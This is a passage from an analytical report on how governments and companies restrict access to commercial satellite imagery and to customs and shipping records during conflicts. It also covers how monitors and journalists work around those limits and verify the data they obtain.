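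*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) is another obstacle. Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. On Vantor's account of its controls, a lawsuit over them would fail for the same reason. A challenge to Planet's March delay would face the same difficulty, because the company called the delay its own decision. A challenge to the indefinite hold would be stronger, because Planet told its customers that the government had requested the hold.

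A newsroom suing over that hold would still have trouble. US law recognises a right to receive information, but only from someone willing to provide it, and Planet agreed to withhold the imagery. Planet is also the best witness to what officials said to it, but it has strong commercial reasons not to testify against them. Judges also tend to defer to the government on military matters in wartime. Even if the newsroom won, a court could forbid officials to repeat the request but would be unlikely to make Planet sell the imagery.

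Congress may replace requests with formal restrictions. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved an intelligence bill that would "enforce restrictions" on vendors under contract with the US government, to stop them from publishing sensitive images that could harm national security. Payload expects the bill would in effect end vendors' self-regulation. Iceye asked that vendors have a say in the process, and Vantor said it was reviewing the bill. By December the committee had also formally asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to draw up a plan for regulating the whole industry, NEWSru.co.il reported.

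Such a law could keep more images from the public than requests do, because vendors with government contracts could no longer refuse. But it would have a published text and legal consequences, so a vendor or a newsroom would know what to challenge. The government would probably answer that a vendor accepts the restriction when it signs the contract and can avoid it by giving up the work, though companies that earn most of their revenue from governments have little choice but to sign.

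## Other countries' rules, and whether foreign satellites fill the gap

A monitor who cannot get an image from a US vendor can try a foreign one, but many foreign vendors of sharp images are based in US allies, several of which have their own laws for withholding imagery. Washington helped bring about some of those laws. A June 2000 agreement with the United States called for Canada to control its commercial satellites in a way comparable to the US system. When Germany drafted its law a few years later, nearly all capable satellites contained American parts that needed US export approval, and Washington expected countries that received such parts to regulate data sales.

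### Germany's two-step check

The Bundestag's *Satellite Data Security Act* (2007) covers "high-grade" satellites that German companies operate or that anyone commands from Germany. The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie (the economics ministry) defines "high-grade" in its *Verordnung zum Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz* (2008). As amended in October 2023, the regulation includes any satellite that can record images with a resolution of 2.5 metres or finer, and sets separate thresholds for radar, thermal and hyperspectral sensors (which split light into dozens of narrow bands).

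Before each sale, the vendor checks whether the request is "sensitive", using fixed tests in the ordinance that leave it no discretion. Schneider and Stahl (2021), in *National Data Security Policy for Space-Based Remote Sensing Systems*, explain that software can run the check because it uses only data about the image, such as its location, age and resolution, not what the image shows. If the request is not sensitive, the vendor can deliver.

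If the request is sensitive, the vendor must apply for a permit from BAFA, the federal export control office, which should decide within a month. BAFA must grant the permit unless the sale would harm Germany's vital security interests, disturb the peaceful coexistence of nations or substantially impair Germany's foreign relations.

The table applies the tests to a newspaper that wants an ordinary optical image from a German satellite. Al Udeid is the US base in Qatar that Iran struck in 2026.

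| Image requested | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Al Udeid, 1 m, one day old | Sensitive | 1.2 m or finer, and less than five days old |
| Al Udeid, 1 m, six days old | Not sensitive | The five days have passed |
| Al Udeid, 2 m, one day old | Not sensitive | Coarser than 1.2 m |
| Gaza, 1 m, one year old | Sensitive | Gaza is a listed area, where age makes no difference |
| Gaza, 3 m, one day old | Not sensitive | Coarser than 2.5 m |

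Germany has a standing five-day delay on the sharpest images of almost the whole world, slightly longer than the 96 hours Planet first imposed in March 2026. Security agencies of NATO and EU members do not have to wait. For the 26 listed areas, which include Israel and the Palestinian territories, Lebanon, Iraq and Ukraine, a newspaper needs BAFA's approval for any image with a resolution of 2.5 metres or finer. The list omits Iran and the Gulf states, so under the 2023 text a German vendor could sell a week-old picture of Tehran more freely than one of Beirut.

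The published list lets monitors look up whether a restriction applies. The government can add a country by amending the ordinance, but it has to publish the change. But Schneider and Stahl, who work at the German Space Agency, describe BAFA's criteria for refusing a permit as internal and probably classified. They report that most sales are not sensitive and that BAFA usually refuses only a small part of the requests it receives. A newsroom that covers wars would presumably meet the restrictions far more often than the average customer, because it wants recent, high-resolution images of places on the list.

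Two other provisions matter to newsrooms. A vendor needs a permit to release images that nobody has requested, so a German company could not post sharp new pictures on its blog without one, as Vantor did in March 2026. The vendor must also record who is expected to handle the images and where those people live, and keep the records open to inspection by the authorities for at least five years. An investigator working on a confidential project might not want to be named in those records. The law generally does not cover resellers once a vendor has made the first sale.

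In a July 2026 lobbying paper, *Satelliten-Lizenzierung in Deutschland*, Planet Labs proposes that Germany replace its image checks with a ban on sales to blacklisted customers, and regulate only satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres or finer. It argues that checking every image is a disproportionate burden for a company that delivers terabytes a day. Planet has a commercial interest in the change, as it was about to open a satellite factory in Berlin and says it may license satellites in Europe. Most monitors would also be better off with a blacklist than with a five-day wait. But the paper presents the blacklist partly as something governments could easily fit into a Europe-wide restriction during a crisis.

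A German licence would not necessarily free Planet's satellites from American control, because a US company that operates satellites from abroad still needs a US licence. It would also not stop Planet from agreeing to another request. The German government has also become a larger customer. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) announced in September that Germany's civil authorities had bought exclusive use of dedicated satellite capacity. If Planet licensed satellites in Germany, the German government would be both its regulator and an important customer, as the US government already is.

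### Canada, Japan, France and others

Canada's law comes closer to American shutter control. Under the *Remote Sensing Space Systems Act* (Government of Canada, 2005), the minister responsible for the Act, in practice the foreign minister, can order a licensed operator to interrupt or restrict any service. The defence minister can do the same to protect Canada's defence or its forces. Each must have reasonable grounds and state how long the order will last, and neither can delegate the decision. The order can take effect immediately, but the operator has at least 15 days to respond. US vendors get neither a fixed end date nor a formal chance to respond.

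A Canadian minister can also forbid anyone to disclose what the order says. A customer might then lose access without the vendor being allowed to explain why, and it is impossible to tell from the public record how often ministers have used the power. According to Space Strategies Consulting's *2022 Independent Review of the Remote Sensing Space Systems Act* (2022), the Act matters less than it once did because it covers only about two dozen satellite systems in a market with hundreds of foreign satellites.

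The Government of Japan's *Act on Ensuring Appropriate Handling of Satellite Remote Sensing Data* (2016) lets the Prime Minister prohibit anyone in Japan who holds regulated satellite data from passing it on. Such an order could bind a newsroom that had already bought an image, if the image was detailed and recent enough to count as regulated, whereas a US directive binds only the satellite's licensee. The Prime Minister must specify the scope and period of the ban and keep it to the minimum necessary, and can only ask companies and people based abroad to comply.

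Even without an order, holders of regulated data in Japan may generally share it only with the satellite's licensed operator, approved government bodies or people the Prime Minister has certified. The Act does not mention the press, but it makes exceptions for courts, parliamentary inquiries and emergencies, and lets the cabinet add others in the public interest.

French law applies to Airbus's Pléiades satellites, the most important foreign source of sharp images for monitors. France's Space Operations Act of 2008 lets the government restrict the business at any time to protect defence, foreign policy or the country's international commitments.

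| Country | Who can stop distribution | Grounds | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | BAFA, by refusing a permit | Vital security interests, peaceful coexistence of nations, foreign relations | Refuses a small share of requests |
| Germany | BAFA, by temporarily banning a vendor's sales | Making the vendor meet its legal duties | Unknown |
| Canada | Foreign minister or defence minister | Foreign relations, international obligations, defence, safety of Canadian forces | Unknown, because orders can be secret |
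| Japan | Prime Minister | International peace, Japan's national security | Unknown |
| France | The government | Defence, foreign policy, international commitments | Stopped sales of Afghanistan images in 2001, before the present law |

India's 2011 remote sensing policy required official clearance before images finer than 1 metre could be released, and its 2023 space policy made a single agency, IN-SPACe, responsible for authorising private operators. In China, the state can also act as an owner. Chang Guang, which runs the large Jilin-1 fleet, grew out of a state research institute and has had backing from the Jilin provincial government, so officials there may not need a formal order to stop a sale.

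### What a photographed state can claim

The UN General Assembly adopted its Principles on Remote Sensing in December 1986. Under them, a photographed state should have access to the data about its territory as soon as the data exist, on a non-discriminatory basis and at a reasonable cost. It should also have access to any analysis held by other states participating in remote sensing, and can ask the state taking the pictures for consultations. Some governments had wanted a right to refuse to be photographed, but the Principles include neither that right nor a veto over sales to others.

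The Principles are a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, and Space Strategies Consulting's review lists them under "soft" (non-binding) law. They also define remote sensing as observation for managing natural resources, land use and environmental protection, so a government could argue that pictures of a bombed radar station fall outside that definition.

The Principles give no rights to journalists, researchers or citizens. Kuwait could cite them to request images of damage on its territory, but a newspaper or the family of someone who died there could not. Iran could request images of Iran, but not of American bases in Kuwait. A photographed state may also, like the vendor, want the images kept secret, in which case its right to request them doesn't help investigators. CJR reports that during the 2026 war, Gulf governments worked to suppress pictures of Iranian drone attacks and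 detained dozens of people.

### How the *Post* authenticated Iran's images

The *Washington Post*'s count of damage at US bases is the best test of whether other sources can replace American satellite images. *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), the *Post* article as reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the method.

The reporters started with 128 satellite images from Iranian state-affiliated media and confirmed that each showed the place named in its caption. They then checked the damage against images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, using several spectral bands to make the damage easier to see, and against Planet's sharper images, which were generally unavailable after 8 March. They excluded 19 of the Iranian images because the Sentinel-2 images were too unclear to confirm or rule out the damage, which left 109. They found no sign of manipulation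 in any of the Iranian images. Two outside analysts, Sam Lair and William Goodhind of the research project Contested Ground, reviewed the work.

The reporters also counted cautiously. When they had no sharp image to compare with an Iranian one, they recorded only one damaged structure, even if the Iranian image seemed to show several. They left out oil refineries and military sites that US allies operated. Their total of 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, from images taken up to 14 April, is therefore probably too low.

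This method works well for exposing an invented strike on a large building. A warehouse 50 metres long and 30 metres wide covers 15 Sentinel-2 pixels, and a forger cannot change what the European satellite recorded. The method is much less reliable for small objects. A forger could add a wrecked radar vehicle to an image of ground that really had burned, and Sentinel-2 images would not reveal the fake because the vehicle would cover only about one pixel. Sharper images are better for checking such details. When Iranian media showed nine damaged fuel bladders (large flexible tanks) at Ali al-Salem Air Base in Kuwait, the *Post* used Planet's images to confirm the damage, according to NDTV.

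### What the Iranian images left out

Authentic images can still mislead if one side chooses which to publish. Iran had good reason to release pictures of its successful strikes but not of its failures. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the Iranian images for the *Post*, concluded that the attacks were precise because there were "no random craters indicating misses". But Iran could have cropped out the misses or withheld images of them, which weakens his conclusion. An independent archive covering every base would have shown both hits and misses.

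The *Post* found damage to ten structures only in Planet's images. Its reporters could search sharp images for such damage only for roughly the first nine days of the war. For the next five weeks, they relied largely on what Iran chose to publish and what was visible at 10-metre resolution, so their count would have missed any smaller damage that Iran did not publicise or did not know about.

Other newsrooms' totals also varied. The *New York Times* found strikes at 14 US sites in the early weeks and CNN later reported damage at 16, while a BBC count put the figure at 20, according to Ara's *The military cost of the Iran war for the United States*. These totals cover different periods and may define a site differently, so the differences do not show that any total is wrong. US Central Command disputed experts' descriptions of the damage as extensive and said such assessments could mislead,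 but gave no specifics. Without current images, outsiders could not check its objection.

### Where other satellites were good enough

Free European data worked well for large subjects. CJR reports that the *New York Times* used Copernicus images to show the scale of Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, and that Bloomberg and others used them to find tankers probably loading near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. A tanker 330 metres long and 60 metres wide covers about 200 pixels at 10-metre resolution. Reuters used images from three types of Sentinel satellite to identify a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres near the same island.

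Journalists investigating Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran for *New Lines Magazine* modelled the smoke with weather and environmental satellite data, matched it to videos from social media, and bought images from Airbus when they needed more detail. Others turned to resellers such as Soar in Australia and UP42 in Berlin, or to South Korea's SI Imaging Services. Airbus declined to tell CJR its policy on images of the region, saying only that it complied with sanctions, export controls and international rules. Newsrooms could buy from Airbus in 2026 but had no assurance that they could continue to do so.

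There are fewer options for the sharpest images. Planet Labs argues in its German lobbying paper that 30-centimetre images are widely available outside the United States, and lists four foreign systems that provide them. Most of these had drawbacks for anyone monitoring the Iran war.

| System | Country | Problem for a monitor of the Iran war |
|---|---|---|
| Pléiades Neo (2 satellites) | France | No stated policy on images of the region |
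| EROS C (2 satellites) | Israel | Israel was fighting in the war |
| Jilin-1 (about 40 satellites) | China | The United States has sanctioned its operator, Chang Guang |
| Beijing-3N (1 satellite) | China | A Chinese supplier with a single satellite |

Planet's paper cites a product page from Apollo Mapping, an American reseller, as evidence that customers can buy Jilin-1 images. The paper also explains that US companies may not do business with anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list, so the product page is weak evidence that an American monitor could lawfully buy a new image.

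### The sanctions on Chinese imagery companies

On 8 May 2026 the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies over satellite images of the war. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026), The Earth Eye supplied images to Iran, and Chang Guang photographed US and allied bases at Iran's request. Chang Guang had been under US sanctions since 2023, and the department says the company had earlier supplied images that Yemen's Houthi movement used to target American forces.

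The formal charge against MizarVision was that it had provided Iran with services or assistance related to arms, but the only conduct the State Department described was that the company had "published open-source images detailing U.S. military activity". The department may have had undisclosed evidence of closer cooperation with Iran. On the published account, the United States penalised a foreign company for publishing the kind of imagery that newsrooms and research groups also publish. However, those groups mostly showed damage after a strike rather than tracking forces that Iran might attack.

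US citizens, residents and companies may not normally deal with a sanctioned company, so a monitor in the United States cannot safely order a new image from Chang Guang or subscribe to MizarVision's service. The main US sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", including photographs, but the Treasury has long read the exemption as covering only material that already exists when the deal is made. An archive image might therefore qualify, but an order for a new one would not. A small organisation would want legal advice before relying on the exemption, and that advice could cost more than the image.

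Monitors elsewhere have more freedom but still face some risk. Three days before the sanctions, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that "any foreign financial institution or commercial actor" enabling Iran could face penalties, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). A bank might therefore refuse a monitor's payment for a picture of a damaged base, even though buying one to publish is hardly enabling Iran. Monitors can still look at images that a sanctioned company posts for free, but would need to authenticate them much as the *Post* did with Iran's images.

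China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* doubts that the sanctions will have much practical effect, which is plausible for companies that sell mainly to Chinese customers. The newsletter also says that MizarVision used images sold from Western satellites. If so, the company was partly repackaging the same supply of images that American monitors had lost, and Western restrictions would reduce what it could offer. The claim also lends some support to the Pentagon's worry that commercial images could reach Iran through intermediaries, though it does not show which Western vendors' images MizarVision used.

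### When foreign supply defeats a restriction

A US restriction does little to stop a monitor who knows where to look, can wait a few days and is looking for something large, such as the burned oil depots, flattened towns and loading tankers of 2026. To see something smaller, the monitor needs a foreign vendor that has a satellite in the right place, can lawfully accept payment and faces no objection from its government. In 2026 Airbus and the South Korean vendors could meet those conditions for some sites, but none of them offered a substitute for Planet's daily archive.

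Allied governments are most likely to restrict images together when they back the same campaign, as France and the United States did over Afghanistan in 2001. In 2026 the United States and Israel fought Iran without France, which may help explain why Airbus images remained on sale. German law makes such cooperation easier because the ministry must consider obligations to NATO and EU partners when it decides which requests count as sensitive. A war involving the whole alliance could cut off images from American, Canadian, French and German sources at about the same time.

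Vendors can also restrict images at the same time without any agreement between governments, as Planet, Maxar and Airbus did over Gaza in 2023. They sell to many of the same defence ministries and face similar criticism if an image helps someone attack allied troops. If they all restricted images of a war, the remaining sources would be free public satellites, vendors outside the alliance and the warring governments. A monitor might again have to start from pictures that one of the combatants chose to release, with only 10-metre images to check them against.

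## How customs and shipping records become public, and how states close them

Monitors' access to trade data depends mostly on what customs authorities must, may or cannot release. A US statute requires customs to publish part of the manifest of every arriving ship. Russian officials stopped publishing trade figures without having to change any law.

### What US customs publishes

Section 1431 of Title 19 of the U.S. Code lists eight kinds of information that the government must disclose from ships' manifests. They include the names and addresses of the importer and the shipper, the general character of the cargo, its weight, the ports of loading and discharge, the country of origin and any trademarks on the packages. The Treasury Secretary can withhold a shipment's details if publishing them would probably lead to injury or property damage, and classified information stays secret. The list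 does not include the goods' value or HS code, and the law does not make public the customs declarations that contain them.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) sells the manifest data to anyone at the cost of producing them. The regulation, in the eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*, still describes CD-ROMs that CBP mails on the next business day, each holding the previous 24 hours of manifest transactions. Each record has 22 fields, including the ship, the estimated arrival date, the bill of lading number, the description of the goods, and the container and seal numbers. The records omit the country of origin, although the statute requires its disclosure. They do list the foreign port where the ship loaded the container, but the goods may only have changed ships there.

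Anyone can buy US manifests from CBP, so officials would gain little by asking a trade-data vendor to withhold them. Another vendor, or a newsroom with some technical skill, could buy the same data. Planet's customers had no other source for its images in 2026, because Planet owned both the satellites and the archive.

Accredited reporters also have the right to examine the manifests and copy from them, although a customs officer reviews their notes. If a reporter misuses the information, both the reporter and the publication can lose access. For exports, reporters may publish the shipper, the cargo and the destination, but not the foreign recipient. A monitor tracing American exports can therefore learn who sent them but has to look for the buyer in another country's records.

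### How a company removes its name

An importer that wants to stay out of the public data sends CBP a certification asking for confidentiality. The importer does not have to show that disclosure would harm it. The certification lasts two years, can be renewed, and can also cover all of the importer's foreign suppliers. CBP then deletes the six fields, out of 22, that hold the names and addresses of the shipper, the recipient and the party the carrier notifies on arrival. Reporters may still copy a protected name from a manifest but may not publish it while the certification lasts.

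International Trade Today reports that CBP used to take 60 to 90 days to process an emailed opt-out request, and that an online form introduced in 2020 cut this to as little as 24 hours. C.H. Robinson's *Maintaining Vessel Manifest Confidentiality*, a freight company's guide for its customers, recommends opting out to stop competitors from linking shipments to a company's name.

The other 16 fields stay public. A monitor might see that twelve containers of "computer parts" reached Los Angeles from Busan without learning whose they were. If a vendor also holds Korean records that include the bill of lading number, the monitor may be able to match the two sets of records and recover the name. Older records can also help, because the regulation doesn't require buyers to delete data they already hold.

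A company under investigation has more reason than most to opt out, and CBP does not ask for an explanation. The companies missing from the data are therefore unlikely to be a random sample of importers, and a search that returns no records may mean only that the company opted out.

Congress dealt with personal privacy separately. Since March 2024, the government has had to remove personal identifiers, such as passport and Social Security numbers, before it releases a manifest. This protects people who ship their household goods and removes almost no information that monitors use.

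### Why air cargo stays secret

Air cargo records are not public because of a badly drafted correction that Congress passed in October 1996. *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (Sack, 2020), a judgment of the federal appeals court in New York, sets out the history. The 1930 tariff act required ships to carry manifests and defined "vessel" to exclude aircraft. Congress made the manifests public in 1984. In July 1996, after a Senate committee had called the different treatment of sea and air cargo "unwarranted and out-of-date", Congress extended disclosure to aircraft by changing "such manifest" to "such vessel or aircraft manifest".

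Three months later, Congress passed a law replacing "such manifest" with "a vessel manifest", but the July law had already split the phrase "such manifest". The House office that compiles the Code applied the instruction as best it could, printing "a vessel vessel or aircraft manifest" with a footnote reading "So in original".

ImportGenius asked CBP in January 2015 for seven months of aircraft manifests, and Panjiva asked two years later for five days' worth. CBP refused ImportGenius and had not yet answered Panjiva when the two vendors sued in October 2017. They argued that the law's printed text plainly included aircraft, while the government argued that Congress had meant to take aircraft out again.

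The court found that the vendors' reading gave the October law no effect, while the government's left the references to "aircraft" and "airport" elsewhere in the list without a purpose. The judges therefore turned to a Senate Finance Committee report, which explained that the October law would limit the section to vessel manifests. They ruled for the government on 17 September 2020, acknowledging that Congress had reversed itself within months but remarking that "Congress is permitted a U-turn". A federal judge in Minnesota had read the same words the other way in 2018.

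In the Associated Press report *Walmart and Intel execs just advised the government to make shipping manifests confidential*, Goodman (2022) attributes the reversal to lobbying by the airline industry. The court decided only what Congress had meant, so its judgment is not evidence that publishing air manifests would do harm. Congress could make the manifests public with a one-line amendment.

Records of cargo that enters by lorry or rail are also closed. Goodman puts sea freight at about half of the $2.7 trillion in goods that enter the United States each year, so the public data cover at most about $1.35 trillion, less the goods of importers that have opted out. This gap matters more to monitors of light, expensive goods such as AI chips, which often travel by air, than to monitors of frozen fish or cheap clothing, which mostly travel by sea.

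### The 2022 proposal to close the rest

In October 2022, the Commercial Customs Operations Advisory Committee, which advises CBP on trade rules, proposed making ship manifests secret as well. The committee was made up of executives from 20 companies, including Walmart, General Motors and Intel, and a member gave the proposal to the Associated Press. The proposal, set out in slides titled *21st Century Customs Framework* (2022), would have deleted the whole list of public items from section 1431 and made all information in ship, aircraft and vehicle manifests confidential.

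The slides listed three reasons: data breaches had become more common and more serious, ship manifests lacked the protection that other manifests had, and the opt-out was so strict that a small variation in a company's name could expose its shipments.

The point about names was fair, since a company that follows the procedure should get what the law promises. But CBP's online form already let companies enter every variation of their names. The data-breach argument was weak because Congress had ordered this disclosure, and a breach is an unauthorised one. It is odd to treat sea and air manifests differently, but opening the air manifests would end the difference just as well.

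Monitors responded by explaining how they used the data. In a typical forced-labour investigation, reporters document abuse at a factory, farm or fishing fleet, then use manifests to trace the products to American importers and sometimes to a supermarket brand. Michael Kanko, the head of ImportGenius, listed other uses, including tracing the importers of contaminated dog treats. He had a commercial interest because his company sells the data, but human rights groups made much the same case. In a protest letter, ATEST (2022), an alliance against slavery and trafficking, and more than 30 other organisations called manifest data essential to enforcing the ban on goods made with forced labour. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Open Letter to CBP on Trade Data Transparency* reproduces the same letter.

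Monitors often know about the factory before CBP does, so outside access to manifests is useful even though CBP enforces that ban and would still see every manifest. Barnes Richardson, a customs law firm, noted CBP's role and continued access when describing the controversy. Martina Vandenberg, a lawyer who opposed the proposal, had petitioned CBP to block shipments of goods suspected of being made by forced labour. Such a petition is much stronger if it names the importer.

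Members of both parties in Congress also opposed the proposal. Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, released a letter on 2 November promising to "vigorously oppose" any such change in the law, and Doggett and Blumenauer (2022), two House Democrats, sent CBP their own letter later that month. On 28 November the committee announced that it would drop the idea after talks with CBP, as Green Worldwide's *COAC Rejects Proposal for Vessel Manifest Data Confidentiality* (2022) also reported. The task force behind the proposal stopped work in June 2023. It declined to endorse CBP's wider reform package because the package did too little to speed up trade, according to ST&R's *Customs Law Reform Effort Needs More Focus on Facilitation, Trade Says*.

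As of August 2026, the regulation still requires CBP to release the data. The 2022 proposal failed partly because it needed an act of Congress, which gave opponents a chance to oppose it publicly. CBP introduced the quicker opt-out through a rule issued without prior notice or comment, on the ground that the rule concerned only the agency's internal management. If enough large importers use the opt-out, they could hide much of what the proposal would have hidden.

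### Russia stops publishing, then publishes less

Russian customs stopped releasing import and export statistics soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The head of the service, Vladimir Bulavin, confirmed the suspension on 21 April 2022, and the last published figures were for January, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Classifies Customs Data as Sanctions Expected to Bite* (2022). He said the measure was temporary and would prevent "incorrect estimates, speculation and discrepancies", according to Reuters' *Russia suspends publication of import export data to avoid speculation*. Before the war, the service had classified only trade in military goods, aircraft and nuclear materials.

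In *Secret Economy*, Starostina (2022) doubted the official explanations and thought the government was more likely hiding the scale of the economic damage, and perhaps new channels for importing sanctioned goods. A source at Rosstat, the state statistics service, told her that the authorities had no formal duty to publish economic statistics. The official plan specifies which ministry must calculate each figure but doesn't require anyone to release it.

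Russian customs partly resumed publication on 13 March 2023. In The Moscow Times's *Russia Resumes Publication of Trade Statistics After Year-Long Pause* (2023), the economist Janis Kluge said Russia had stopped publishing to keep outsiders from measuring the effect of sanctions in real time and refining them. He thought it had resumed because better information would help the Kremlin manage the economy. According to Interfax's *Imports to Russia up 9% in 5M* (2023), by June customs had again paused publication of some of the new data, and its acting head said nobody should expect detailed figures soon.

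Hellenic Shipping News' *Russia’s dependence on exports to Asia rises as business with Europe falls* reports that for the whole of 2023, Russian customs still released two tables, one by world region and one by broad product group, but kept the tonnage secret. Russia imported goods worth $285.1 billion that year, of which $187.5 billion, or about two-thirds, came from Asia. The tables did not show whether the Asian goods came from China, Turkey or Kazakhstan, or whether a rise in machinery imports meant tractors or machine tools, and a sanctions researcher needs to know both. ACCIÓ's *Rússia*, a country profile from Catalonia's trade agency that includes figures for 2025, notes that Russia has published no detailed data by partner country since 2022.

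In 2025 Russian customs went further and stopped recording many product categories in its central database of import statistics, according to The Insider (2025), a Russian investigative outlet. If the report is right, the database now has gaps that neither a leak nor a later change of policy could easily fill, and the government has lost a reliable record for its own use. This suggests that it considered leaks a serious enough problem to accept that loss.

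### India makes it a crime to publish names

In 2022, India made it a crime to publish the customs details of identifiable companies, though it kept publishing official totals. The government's stated aim, according to Mishra and Roychoudhury of the *Business Standard*, was to protect the data that importers and exporters submit in their declarations.

Tax Management India's *Insertion of new section 135AA* (2022) reproduces the first version, which covered any information about the value, classification or quantity of goods entering or leaving India. Under that wording, an economist could have committed an offence by publishing a chart of rice exports. The customs board replied to an opposition politician that it meant to punish only private firms that illicitly published transaction-level data, according to StudyCafe's *CBIC Clarifies Proposed Clause in Customs Act Focused at Hackers and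 Criminals*. The Business Standard's editorial *Poor drafting* called the whole idea bad.

Parliament narrowed the clause before passing it in March. The offence now applies only if the publication reveals who was involved, according to *Union Budget 2022* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Khaitan & Co. The final text, in lawx.in's *Section 135AA of The Customs Act, 1962*, took effect on 30 March 2022. It covers information that an importer or exporter has given to customs, and the maximum penalty is six months in prison, a fine of 50,000 rupees, or both. Publication is lawful if another law requires it, the company concerned specifically agrees, or the government publishes the data.

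An offender can avoid prosecution by paying a settlement, which India's *Customs (Compounding of Offences) Amendment Rules, 2022* set at 100,000 rupees for a first offence and more for each later one. The first-offence payment is twice the highest fine a court could impose, so the offender is in effect paying to avoid the risk of prison. A large data vendor could treat the payment as a business expense, but a freelance reporter would find that much harder, and the threat of prison may matter more to an individual than to a company.

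The section has no exception for journalism or research. Suppose a newspaper obtains a customs declaration showing that an Indian company exported 500 aircraft parts. It could report that Indian companies exported such parts, but naming the exporter alongside the quantity would be a crime unless the exporter agreed. Under American law, by contrast, the company's name is public until the company asks CBP to hide it.

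The Indian text leaves two points open to argument. A vendor that shows records only to paying subscribers might claim that it has not made them "available for the public". A monitor who finds the same shipment in records from the buyer's country could argue that the information came from a foreign authority, not from a declaration to Indian customs. Few small organisations would want to be the first to test either argument in court.

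### China cuts off ship positions and company data

China's restrictions mostly affected the records that monitors use alongside customs data. To help avoid collisions, large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Receivers on shore pick up the signals within a few dozen nautical miles, and companies buy and combine the data to track ships worldwide. Over about three weeks from late October 2021, the number of signals available from ships in Chinese waters fell by around 90%, according to the shipping data company VesselsValue.

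The ships were still transmitting, but many Chinese data providers had stopped passing their signals to foreign customers around the time that two new laws on data security and personal information took effect. Most observers attributed this to caution, because providers could not be sure what the laws allowed them to send abroad. This resembled the voluntary withholding of satellite images, except that the providers were responding to a vague law rather than a request.

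Satellites can also receive AIS signals, so trackers could still follow ships on the open sea. The loss mattered most in crowded ports, where satellite reception is poor because thousands of signals overlap. A monitor could see a ship approach Shanghai and leave days later but might not learn which terminal it had used or which other vessel had come alongside.

In 2023 foreign users also began to lose access to Chinese company information. Wind, a large financial data provider, restricted what some customers abroad could see, and the company-search services Qichacha and Tianyancha became hard or impossible to use from outside mainland China. A revised anti-espionage law, in force from July 2023, extended the offence of espionage to cover data related to national security, without closely defining which data that includes. Researchers who ask someone in China to run a search for them may therefore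 expose that person to prosecution.

A manifest often gives only a company's name, so monitors need company registers to find out who the company is connected to. A register can show, for example, that an unknown trading firm in Shenzhen shares an address or a director with a sanctioned manufacturer. China's restrictions made such links harder to prove, even for shipments that American customs had already made public.

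### How researchers kept tracking goods to Russia

The first substitute for Russian trade statistics was data from Russia's trading partners. Finland continued to publish its figures, and Finnish Customs' *Exports to Russia decreased in April 2022 by 58 per cent* (2022) gives that month's exports as €144.3 million. Exports in the machinery category fell by 83%. By October, the data company Knoema had assembled a dashboard of exports to Russia from the country's major trading partners, described in its *Russian Foreign Trade in 2022* (2022).

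Partner data worked best for the countries that imposed sanctions, which had strong reason to count carefully. Those countries had supplied around 50% of Russia's imports in 2021, according to *A game of cat and mouse*, a report by the Warsaw research centre OSW. Starostina puts the share from states that Russia calls "unfriendly" at about 62%, perhaps because she counts a different set of countries. On either figure, a large part of the trade came from other countries, and evasion would tend to increase that part. A government that profits from re-exporting sanctioned goods has little reason to publish detailed records of them.

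Partner statistics also don't include company names. To find out who was supplying Russian factories, researchers used shipment-level Russian customs records, which vendors kept selling while the official statistics were closed. In April 2023 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* published an analysis of American-branded chips entering Russia, based partly on records from Export Genius, an Indian vendor. Most of the larger shipments had come through Hong Kong and mainland China. The Indian offence would not cover the sale of these Russian records, because it applies only to data on goods entering or leaving India.

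How vendors obtain records like these is rarely clear. A customs official may have sold a copy, a broker may have passed on clients' declarations, or someone may have leaked the database. Vendors have commercial reasons not to name their sources, and a source inside Russia could face prison. So the monitor has to judge a record without knowing who has handled it.

| Where the vendor got the record | What may be wrong with it | How to test it |
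|---|---|---|
| Official release of manifests | Companies that opted out, vague descriptions | Search for name variations and match bill of lading numbers |
| Partner country's statistics | No company names, goods sent on through third countries | Compare several countries' figures over the same months |
| Official or broker selling copies | Missing or altered entries, possibly an illegal sale | Compare with invoices, company registers and published totals |
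| Anonymous leak | The same faults, and a leaker with unknown motives | Compare with a second copy from an unrelated source |

The most persuasive way researchers tested Russian records was against physical evidence. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, examined Western components recovered from Russian weapons in Ukraine and compared them with trade records. A match shows that parts of that kind reached Russia's arms industry, but not that a particular shipment ended up in a particular missile. Researchers also looked up the named traders in company registers and found that some firms had been founded weeks after the invasion. They could also add up the individual shipments and compare the total with what partner countries reported.

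These tests work well against a wholly invented database, because a forger would have to make thousands of entries agree with foreign records the forger does not control. They work much less well against a few false entries in a genuine database. Someone who wanted to discredit a competitor or embarrass a newspaper could add three shipments to a leaked file without noticeably changing the totals. Before accusing a named company, a monitor needs a second document for that shipment, such as an invoice or a bill of lading, or at least a response from the company.

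Even an accurate record can be hard to use. A newspaper may be willing to rely on a leaked declaration, but a court may want to know who produced it and how it reached the witness. Banks and exporters who screen customers with vendor data have a milder version of this problem, because they cannot easily justify refusing a sale based on a record that nobody will vouch for.

### Weighing secrecy against access

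Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some trade data private, because a competitor can use manifests to identify a firm's suppliers, estimate its volumes and approach the same factories. But the United States has published importers' manifest data since 1984, and any importer that objects can opt out for two years at a time without giving a reason. Since opting out is this easy, protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to close everyone's records.

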